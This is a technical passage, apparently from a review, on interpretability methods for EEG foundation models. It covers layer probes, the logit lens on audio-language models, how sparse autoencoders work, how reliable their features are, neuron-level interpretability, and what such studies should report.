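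They began with the final layer averaged over all electrodes and times. They then compared up to five summaries of that layer, some of which kept electrodes separate or added the variation over time, and picked the best. Finally, they kept that summary and picked the best layer. They made both choices on development data and tested on people whom the classifiers had not seen. Averaging their scores over the five models gives the following results, in percent:

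| Task | Final layer, plain average | Final layer, best summary | Best layer, same summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement | 53.9 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| N170 | 61.6 | 68.4 | 75.1 |
| N400 | 66.6 | 73.0 | 76.4 |

The first row is balanced accuracy, and the others are AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 50 in every row. The summary accounts for about 86% of the total gain for imagined movement, 65% for the N400 and 51% for the N170.

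Choosing a better summary helped in all 15 combinations of model and task, and choosing a layer helped further in 12. Their relative contributions varied a lot. On imagined movement, changing the summary alone raised CBraMod from 50.42% to 76.09%, and choosing a layer added only 0.07 points. This is probably because left-hand and right-hand movements differ mainly in which side of the head responds, and averaging over electrodes removes that difference. For REVE on the N170, the summary added 2.50 points and the layer 7.40. On a fourth task, emotion recognition, no model gained reliably from choosing a layer.

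The last layers seem to specialise in the pretraining task. In two matched encoders with different pretraining goals, the final layer scored 69.42% and 63.82% on the N170, below the 70.59% of a randomly initialised one, while the selected layers reached about 74.4%. Light fine-tuning removed this disadvantage in CBraMod. When Fu and colleagues added small trainable adapters to every layer, the final layer rose from 68.77% to 79.57%, slightly above the middle layer they had chosen beforehand. The final layer may also have kept the information. Adding what was new in the middle layer helped when they compressed each layer to 200 numbers, but gave no consistent gain when classifiers received the full activations.

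Each layer in these profiles gets a freshly trained classifier, so the profiles are not lens readings. But they show how a lens could fail if its head averages over electrodes, since it could then give chance-level readings from a layer that contains plenty of usable information.

Fu and colleagues trained probes to predict the size of the N170 response at one electrode, which depends on precise timing. In CBraMod, R² fell from 0.876 after the first layer to 0.181 after the last. If REVE and LaBraM behave similarly, a spectral decoder attached to an early layer might recover some of the missing phase.

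### Sound models that do have words

Models that take audio as input and answer in text are a useful comparison, because their input is a signal and their vocabulary is ordinary language. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to three such models at the last word of prompts such as "The speaker's gender is". It compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, which in effect turns the vocabulary into a classification head. The labels covered gender, language, emotion and animal sounds, with 500 recordings each.

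The lens generally became more accurate with depth for recordings that the model got right, but for those it got wrong, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell. Part of this difference follows from how the recordings were sorted, since those with a wrong final answer must score zero at the last layer. To test the intermediate peak, Yang and colleagues took the activation from the layer where the lens did best on failed examples, scaled it by 1.25, and added it five layers further up. One model's accuracy on animal sounds rose by 16.3% in relative terms, more than when the layer was chosen at random. The model had identified only about 19% of the animals, so the gain was probably around three percentage points.

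They also report that models are more accurate on attributes they resolve in earlier layers. The correlation was −0.75 in one model, but in the other two it was significant only with gender left out.

Glazer and colleagues applied the ordinary logit lens to the text-producing halves of Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, using 600 recordings in six languages. The probability of the word fragment the model finally chose stayed low until about layer 20 of 32, then climbed steeply. From around layer 25, the leading alternatives also sounded more like the final choice. One could make the same comparison in a brain-to-speech decoder, where an alternative that sounds like the final choice suggests something different from one with a similar meaning.

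*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that listen and talk at the same time, using tokens for both text and entries from an audio codebook. While a user was speaking to one of these models, PersonaPlex, the lens often showed the user's next word in the middle layers. After "their", it showed "own" and "pros", and the user then said "pros". The last layers predicted the model's own output, usually silence. A tuned lens would probably have missed the user's next word, because it learns to match the final output.

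They then tracked the probability of the audio code that the user produced next. When a user interrupted the model, this probability took about 0.6 seconds to recover. Adding a vector that pushed the activations towards their listening pattern raised the share of interruptions answered correctly from 28% to 45%, so the pattern affects behaviour.

Chang and colleagues could use a lens on audio codes, which have no names, because they knew which code came next. The same approach should work for LaBraM. A researcher could hide a patch, look up its true code with the tokenizer, and follow that code's probability through the layers, starting from the baseline that depends only on electrode and time.

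## How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a frozen model's activations. It rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will match one feature of the model. An SAE needs no labels or output head, so it is not limited, as the logit lens is, to what the output head can express.

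Researchers first run the model on many inputs and save the activations at one layer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, collected 8 billion of them from a one-layer language model. The encoder then turns each activation h into a value for every latent:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc).

The matrix W_enc has one row per latent, b_dec and b_enc are learned offsets, and σ sets most of the values to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's dictionary direction dᵢ by the latent's value and adds up the results:

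ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small on average. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer with 512 units. With that many directions and no limit on how many could be active at once, an autoencoder could copy every activation without learning meaningful features.

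### Three directions in two dimensions

We return to the two-unit layer that stores alpha, a muscle twitch and an epileptic discharge, and assume that training has found exactly the right dictionary: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). The encoder's rows are the same three directions, the offsets are zero, and σ keeps the k largest positive values.

A clip with only a twitch, at strength 1.8, has the activation (−0.9, 1.559). Its dot products with the three directions are −0.9, 1.8 and −0.9. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the 1.8, and the decoder returns exactly the original activation.

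When a clip contains alpha and a twitch, both at strength 1, both readings are again half the true strength. With k = 2, the SAE therefore picks the right two latents but reconstructs the activation (0.5, 0.866) as (0.25, 0.433). With k = 1, it keeps only one of them. If it keeps alpha, the reconstruction is (0.5, 0), which omits the twitch.

Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the pair, but the lone twitch would then come out at 3.6. Tilting the rows doesn't work either, because alpha would need a different row depending on which other feature is present. To measure alpha correctly alongside a twitch, its row would have to be (1, 0.577), which gives 1 for alpha and 0 for the twitch. Alongside a discharge, it would have to be (1, −0.577). *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that when features outnumber dimensions,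 an encoder that makes a single pass cannot recover every sparse combination.

An older method, sparse coding, searches for the best combination of latents separately for each activation. Here it would find the correct strengths of 1 and 1 if it allowed only positive strengths. If it also allowed negative ones, it could instead use the discharge latent alone, at a strength of −1, because −d₃ equals d₁ + d₂.

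*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as a fast approximation to this search. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs partly because they can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a search might recover features the model itself cannot access, because the model's layers, like an SAE, make only a single pass.

Adding a search after training may not help much. In simulations, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced a trained SAE's encoder with an iterative search but kept its dictionary. This still performed worse than a method that had used search to learn its dictionary, so the shortfall came from the SAE's dictionary.

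### Four ways to enforce sparsity

| Method | Latents that stay active | What it fixes | Remaining drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Any with a positive value | Makes sparsity easy to train | Shrinks the values of useful latents |
| TopK | The k largest for each token | Avoids shrinkage; sets the number directly | Same number for every token |
| BatchTopK | The n × k largest in a batch of n tokens | Lets the number vary between tokens | Needs a separate threshold after training |
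| JumpReLU | Any above its own learned threshold | Removes weak false activations without shrinkage | Number can be set only by trial and error |

The L1 version uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adds λ(z₁ + … + zₘ) to the loss. For the lone twitch, the loss is (1.8 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1.8 − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, the best value is 1.6 instead of 1.8, even though the right latent is active. Halving the encoder's output and doubling the length of each dictionary direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix each direction's length at 1.

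Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps only the k largest latent activations. To check for shrinkage, they kept the same latents active and searched for activation values that reconstructed the input better. The values tended to rise in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs.

However, the choice of k affects how many features TopK recovers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

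Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the largest latent activations across a whole batch, an average of k per token, instead of the k largest for each token. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold determines which latents are active, so a token's latents no longer depend on the rest of the batch. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both language models they tested. In the larger model, Gemma 2 2B, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every setting, but it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at k = 16. Letting the number of active latents vary seems sensible for brain recordings, where a quiet stretch can come just before a seizure.

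JumpReLU can remove small false activations without shrinking larger true ones, which a plain ReLU can't do. Suppose that overlap with other features gives the twitch latent a value of 0.3 when there is no twitch. With a plain ReLU, lowering the latent's offset by 0.3 removes the false activation but also reduces a true 1.8 to 1.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 sets values up to 0.3 to zero and leaves larger values, including the 1.8, unchanged.

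In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined this with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their total size. A tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on the loss for any one input, so ordinary training can't adjust the threshold. They therefore estimated the average effect from the inputs whose values fell close to the threshold.

### How good is the reconstruction?

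The basic trade-off is between the average number of active latents per token, often written L0, and the fraction of variance unexplained. This fraction is the total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average activation. If that average is zero, the clip with alpha and a twitch has 25% of its variance unexplained with k = 2 and 75% with k = 1.

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately from few latents and still be useless. A dictionary with one direction for every degree of the circle would rebuild any arrow on the graph paper almost perfectly from one latent. But alpha together with a twitch would have its own latent at 60 degrees, and nothing would indicate that the two are separate. Gao and colleagues make the same point about an infinitely wide dictionary.

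Some latents stop activating during training and waste capacity. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without precautions, up to 90% of their latents died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, by initializing the encoder as a copy of the dictionary and training dead latents to reconstruct what the active latents had missed. Bricken and colleagues instead reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

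A more demanding check is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the rest of the model. A direction with little variance may matter a great deal to the output, even though losing it would barely change the squared error. Gao and colleagues tried this in GPT-4 with their largest SAE. It scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% is the model's performance with the activation set to zero and 100% is the intact model's performance. Yet the model's predictions had become only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The score was still high because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

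Smaller models' activations can be easier to reconstruct. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a two-layer transformer that predicts missing diagnoses in people's medical histories. The SAEs explained over 99.7% of the variance, and the model's top prediction stayed the same at more than 98% of positions. A brain decoder with only two or three classes could keep the same top prediction quite easily, so comparing the full probabilities would be a better test.

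### Giving a latent a name

Training produces numbered latents without labels. To interpret a latent, researchers usually begin by looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. Bricken and colleagues interpreted one of their latents as responding to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. The share was 98% for activations above 5 but only 25% when the latent was barely active, so the strongest examples alone would have made the latent look more selective than it was.

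They also measured how often Arabic text failed to activate the latent. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activity correlated with a score for Arabic script at 0.74. Some of the gaps occurred because a different latent responded to exactly the several examples of the prefix "al-" that this one missed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) automated the descriptions and found the latents easier to interpret than the components from comparable methods. Automatic scores can be too high, though. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well because it covers all the inputs that activate the latent, even though it also covers many that don't. A fair test therefore includes similar inputs that should not activate the latent.

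When researchers compare thousands of latents with labels, some latents will match by chance. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 4,285 latents from models of CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results against 141 later diagnoses. They divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of pairs tested, 604,185. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 latents, and 74.3% of these associations replicated in 17,224 patients at another site.

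A correlation that isn't due to chance can still lead researchers to give a latent the wrong name. Antal and colleagues point out that a latent for acid reflux will also appear to respond to gastritis, because people with reflux often have gastritis too. They looked for context beyond what would be normal for the diagnoses that activate each latent. Sleep could cause the same confusion in EEG. If patients with some disorder slept more during their recordings, a latent for slow waves would correlate with the disorder.

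Editing the input gives more direct evidence. Antal and colleagues added or removed gastritis near a reflux diagnosis in medical histories, then measured the latent's activation again. In an EEG model, one could filter out the alpha band and check whether a supposed alpha latent stops activating.

### Testing what a latent does

All of this is evidence about encoding, and an SAE, like a probe, may pick up a pattern that the model never uses. To test for use, researchers change the latent's value from z to z′ and follow the effect on the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend making the edit as

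h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where D is the matrix of dictionary directions. This keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Simply running the model on the edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of that error.

In the clip with alpha and a twitch, the SAE gives both latents the value 0.5. Ablating the twitch latent with the formula changes the activation from (0.5, 0.866) to (0.75, 0.433), which is alpha at full strength plus half the twitch. Because half the twitch remains, the test would probably underestimate how much the model relies on it. Using the edited reconstruction instead would give (0.5, 0), which removes the whole twitch but also half of alpha, so a change in the output could be due to either loss.

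When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters in the example they describe. Ablating a latent also tends to have a narrower effect than ablating a single channel of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues measured how widely the effects spread over GPT-2's possible output tokens, and found 10–14% for latents and 60% for channels.

Steering pushes a latent up instead. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the Arabic latent at its highest observed value, which shifted the continuation towards Arabic script. Antal and colleagues defined one unit of steering as the 75th percentile of a latent's nonzero activations, and pushed each latent by up to two units in either direction. They note that a push of minus one differs from an ablation because it subtracts a fixed amount whether or not the latent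 was active.

Any large enough edit to the activations will probably change the output somehow, so Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest comparing an edit to a latent with other edits of the same size and checking outputs that should stay the same. Even if the edit passes both checks, some doubt remains about whether the latent is a real unit of the model's computation.

### Transcoders and nested dictionaries

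A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward step's output from that step's input. Its latents therefore describe what the step does instead of what an activation contains. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), each latent's encoder vector determines how active it is, and its decoder vector determines what it contributes to the output. This makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies transcoders with 163,840 latents each to language models, and *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies them to a model of cells.

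Matryoshka SAEs address absorption, a side effect of sparsity. Suppose a general feature p, such as "epileptic discharge", is present whenever a more specific feature c, such as "discharge over the left temple", is present. If each feature had its own latent, a discharge over the left temple would activate both. The SAE can use one active latent instead of two by giving the specific latent the direction p + c and keeping the general latent inactive in those cases. The general latent then represents "epileptic discharge, except over the left temple". Larger dictionaries create more opportunities for absorption.

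Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found a real case in a small language model. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one responded to female words and names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had a latent of its own. Their solution trains nested dictionaries together, minimising

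Σₘ ‖h − ĥ(first m latents)‖²

over several sizes m. The first latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, so they can't leave gaps for more specific latents to fill. This reduced absorption at a small cost in reconstruction. It does not ensure that the same latents reappear when training is repeated, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

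A latent's value also gives only the strength of a feature, not its location. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) tested an ordinary SAE on a digit moving across an image, and the active latents kept changing. Their version gives each latent a map of where it is active, and the same latents stayed active as the digit moved. Such maps matter less for EEG models with one token per electrode per second, because the token already identifies the location. They could matter for models such as SleepFM, whose tokens average over channels.

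### From the visual cortex to language models and back

Sparse coding came to language models from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field proposed that simple cells in the primary visual cortex represent natural images with as few active units as possible. They proposed this to explain why the cells respond to edges of a particular position, orientation and scale.

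They wrote each image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns and minimised the squared error plus a penalty on the weights. One penalty they tried was the sum of the weights' absolute values, called the L1 penalty. For each patch, they searched for the best weights and then slightly adjusted the patterns. After about 400,000 presentations of patches from ten photographs of natural scenes, most of the 192 patterns were small oriented edges, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells. The match was approximate, as the patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells. The method also did not explain the cells' preference for particular directions of motion.

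The follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), describes codes with more units than the input has effective dimensions. Such codes later became important for language models because of superposition.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in between in *From superposition to sparse codes*. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues converted word vectors into sparse, non-negative codes. This raised precision from 46% to 92% in a test of how well people could interpret individual dimensions. The sparse codes predicted fMRI signals about as well as the original vectors did. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the language model BERT. Two groups independently applied SAEs to language models in 2023, and Gao and colleagues applied them to GPT-4 a year later.

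Researchers have since trained SAEs on networks that take spikes, EEG or fMRI as input. A latent in these SAEs describes something the network has computed from recorded brain activity, whereas a sparse unit in Olshausen and Field's work stood for a neuron.

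## How far sparse autoencoder features can be trusted

Most of what researchers know about the reliability of SAEs comes from language models and artificial data. Researchers can test SAEs on language models using billions of tokens and examples that anyone can read, and with artificial data they can compare the SAE's features with the true ones. A model trained on recordings from a few dozen patients has none of these advantages, so the problems found in those easier settings are probably at least as bad for such a model.

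### Two runs, two dictionaries

An SAE starts training with random weights, and different starting weights can produce a different dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction whose cosine similarity to that latent was at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less).

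On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but at a similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

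The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this lower activity by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, removing the unstable ones harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words. In brain recordings, though, a rarely active latent may be the interesting one, since an epileptic discharge can take up a tiny share of a recording.

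Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. Suppose a brain decoder stores the direction of a hand movement as an angle on our sheet of graph paper, and all angles are equally common. One SAE might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Both reconstruct the activations equally well. Every direction in one dictionary is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent has a match, even though the two dictionaries cover the same plane and differ only in how they divide it.

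Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of one run occupied a subspace (a higher-dimensional version of the plane) with fewer effective dimensions than that of the stable latents, and its main directions closely approximated those in other runs. They also built artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter. This shows the explanation can work, but they don't claim it covers every unstable latent in a real model.

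### Dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues noticed feature splitting, where one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. One of their latents responded to base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger dictionary had three latents for different kinds of base64 text. If splitting were the only effect of size, a larger dictionary would represent the same features in more detail.

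Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that a larger SAE not only represents information in finer detail but also captures some that a smaller one misses entirely. They added latents from a 1,536-latent GPT-2 dictionary to a 768-latent one. Latents that closely resembled an existing one usually made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. But 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, and latents like these tended to improve reconstruction. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure".

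Larger dictionaries also merge features. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape, but two have to be active at once. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active, so a sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" plus "square". In the same way, a dictionary trained on an EEG model could end up with a latent for each waveform at each electrode but none for the waveform itself.

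To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first SAE's 49,152 dictionary directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they may not fully describe many of the latents.

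Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They still think SAEs may be useful and recommend trying several sizes for each task. So the number of latents found for deep sleep in a brain decoder, for example, depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

### Latents that miss their own concept

Absorption, described in the previous section, can leave a latent for mathematics inactive on a passage about algebra because a narrower latent activates instead. A list of the mathematics latent's strongest examples would not reveal this, since it contains only passages on which that latent was active.

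Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps in an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They showed another language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the latent. They gave the model no description of the latent, so a badly worded description could not cause a miss.

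Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor passages don't explain this, because people who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of those that drew no response as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE.

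Only 6% of the clear-looking latents performed this badly. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude almost four-fifths of the latents they sampled because they were too rare or stopped responding when the passage was shortened. The excluded latents could well be worse.

An EEG researcher could take every sleep spindle (a short burst of 11 to 16 Hz activity) that experts have marked in new patients and count how many activate the latent, since a language model can't write new examples of spindles. If few do, the latent may represent spindles but miss many of them, or the researcher may have given it the wrong name.

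### Probes and random controls

When labels are available, a simple probe usually detects a feature better than a latent does. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features. Some of these features tended to occur together, and some occurred only when a more general one was present. They scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature, using F1, which is high only if a detector finds most cases and raises few false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974. When more latents were allowed to be active, the SAEs found more cases but also raised more false alarms.

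These activations are sums of feature directions by construction, so the SAEs can't have failed because the features were stored in some other form. But the comparison somewhat favours the probes, which were given the correct answer for every feature, while the SAEs had only 4,096 latents and no labels. The result is a good reason to use a probe for sleep stages that a clinician has already scored, but it is less informative about properties that nobody has labelled.

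Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

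They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. In one control, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. This SAE nearly matched ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

The result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because training can still move such a direction much closer to a real feature. The direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions completely fixed, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of SAE, and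 the score for editing facts fell from roughly 0.73 to around 0.6 in another.

When detecting a concept from a single latent, an SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70 at one sparsity setting, the same as a fully trained one. Anyone who searches a dictionary of more than 70,000 latents for the one that best predicts a diagnosis therefore runs a serious risk of finding a chance match. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

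A randomly initialised model is another useful control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still score well on automatic interpretability, but few were stable across runs. Interpretability scores alone would not have revealed this instability. Benchmarks also need controls, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes SAEs with random or shuffled weights and a perfect SAE that returns the true features.

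Artificial data may still miss something important about real networks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore trained a small language model on children's stories, with units designed to be easy to identify. Each feed-forward step has 8,192 neurons, only eight of which are active at a time, and its output is the sum of eight known vectors. An SAE with 8,192 latents, eight of them active, could in principle learn exactly those vectors.

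The sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered the true vectors poorly, with an average similarity of 0.465 between a true vector and the nearest dictionary direction. A transcoder of the same size reached 0.709, and it still did better when the researchers changed the sparsity or the type of SAE. They suggest that an SAE can learn directions that are convenient for reconstruction, whereas a transcoder also has to reproduce the computation. The model tested has only five layers, so the size of the gap may differ in other networks, but a transcoder seems worth trying on the feed-forward steps of a neural-data model.

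### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because interpreting single neurons seemed hopeless. In a 2023 paper in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken and colleagues described a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suggested superposition as a possible cause.

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it. In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90%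 of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs.

He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things grew outwards from one starting point. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the percentages preliminary and notes that they depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one thing.

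In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

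Readable neurons could still be too numerous to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), its sparsity figures come from a single model, in which keeping about 8% of the neurons in the selected parts raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

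The *Sparse Transformer* experiments also give some support to the older view. When the same researchers trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate the layer of 8,192, each new neuron drew most of its activity from roughly 150 of the original ones. One new neuron combined parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. But the new layer was trained only to imitate, and a network trained normally might organise its neurons better. Cammarata reports that smaller versions of his image model had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

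All this evidence comes from image and language models and may not apply to networks trained on EEG or spikes. Shone and Dunlap's approach would also be less informative in a brain decoder with only three outputs, because almost every neuron would seem to do one thing.

Checking the neurons first takes little work because, unlike sparse autoencoder features, they need no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons in language models steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. These neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

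### What SAEs are still good for

An SAE can reveal something that nobody thought to label. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes some of the features that Bricken and colleagues found, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements. A probe would also have detected nutrition statements, but only if someone had thought to train one for them.

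A dictionary doesn't have to be unique to suggest useful hypotheses. If a latent leads a researcher to notice an unfamiliar waveform before seizures, it has been useful even if another run would have split that waveform between two latents. The researcher can then measure the waveform directly in new patients. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of unit itself as a hypothesis. They also argue that a mechanism found inside a model is only a source of hypotheses about the world, which need independent evidence.

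### What a study on brain recordings should report

Scarce data probably make stability harder to achieve. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each of their main SAEs on a billion tokens. LaBraM uses one token per electrode per second. At that rate, an hour of 23-channel EEG gives 82,800 tokens, so a billion would take about 12,000 hours, nearly five times as much EEG as LaBraM was trained on. Tokens from the same patient also resemble one another, so they provide less new information than the same number of tokens from different patients.

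A study should retrain the SAE on different groups of participants as well as with different random seeds, because a latent that appears only when one patient is in the training data may reflect something specific to that patient. The paper should give the reappearance rate of every latent it names, since the average can be high even when the most important latent rarely reappears. If individual latents don't match across training runs, the study should compare the subspaces they span. It should also check whether the main finding holds with at least one other dictionary size.

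Studies should also report how they match latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs latents one to one and, in its strictest measure, requires similarities above 0.7 for both the encoder and the dictionary directions. Researchers have also matched latents across seeds in models of heart signals. A fixed threshold can be misleading in a narrow network. In a layer with 16 units, a dictionary of 4,096 random directions would contain a match above 0.7 for almost any latent, so studies should also give the match rate expected by chance.

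A study that claims a latent detects something should report how many marked events the latent finds in new participants and how many false alarms it raises. For comparison, the study should also test a probe on the full activations, the best single neuron and a simple measure such as power in one frequency band on the same participants. An SAE trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much of the result comes from the recordings and the architecture alone.

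Researchers have found that edit size is a confound in EEG models, so tests of whether the model uses a latent should compare editing that latent with other edits of the same size, as Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest. Even with that control, a small effect doesn't rule out that the model uses the latent, because Hu and colleagues point out that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a removed component.

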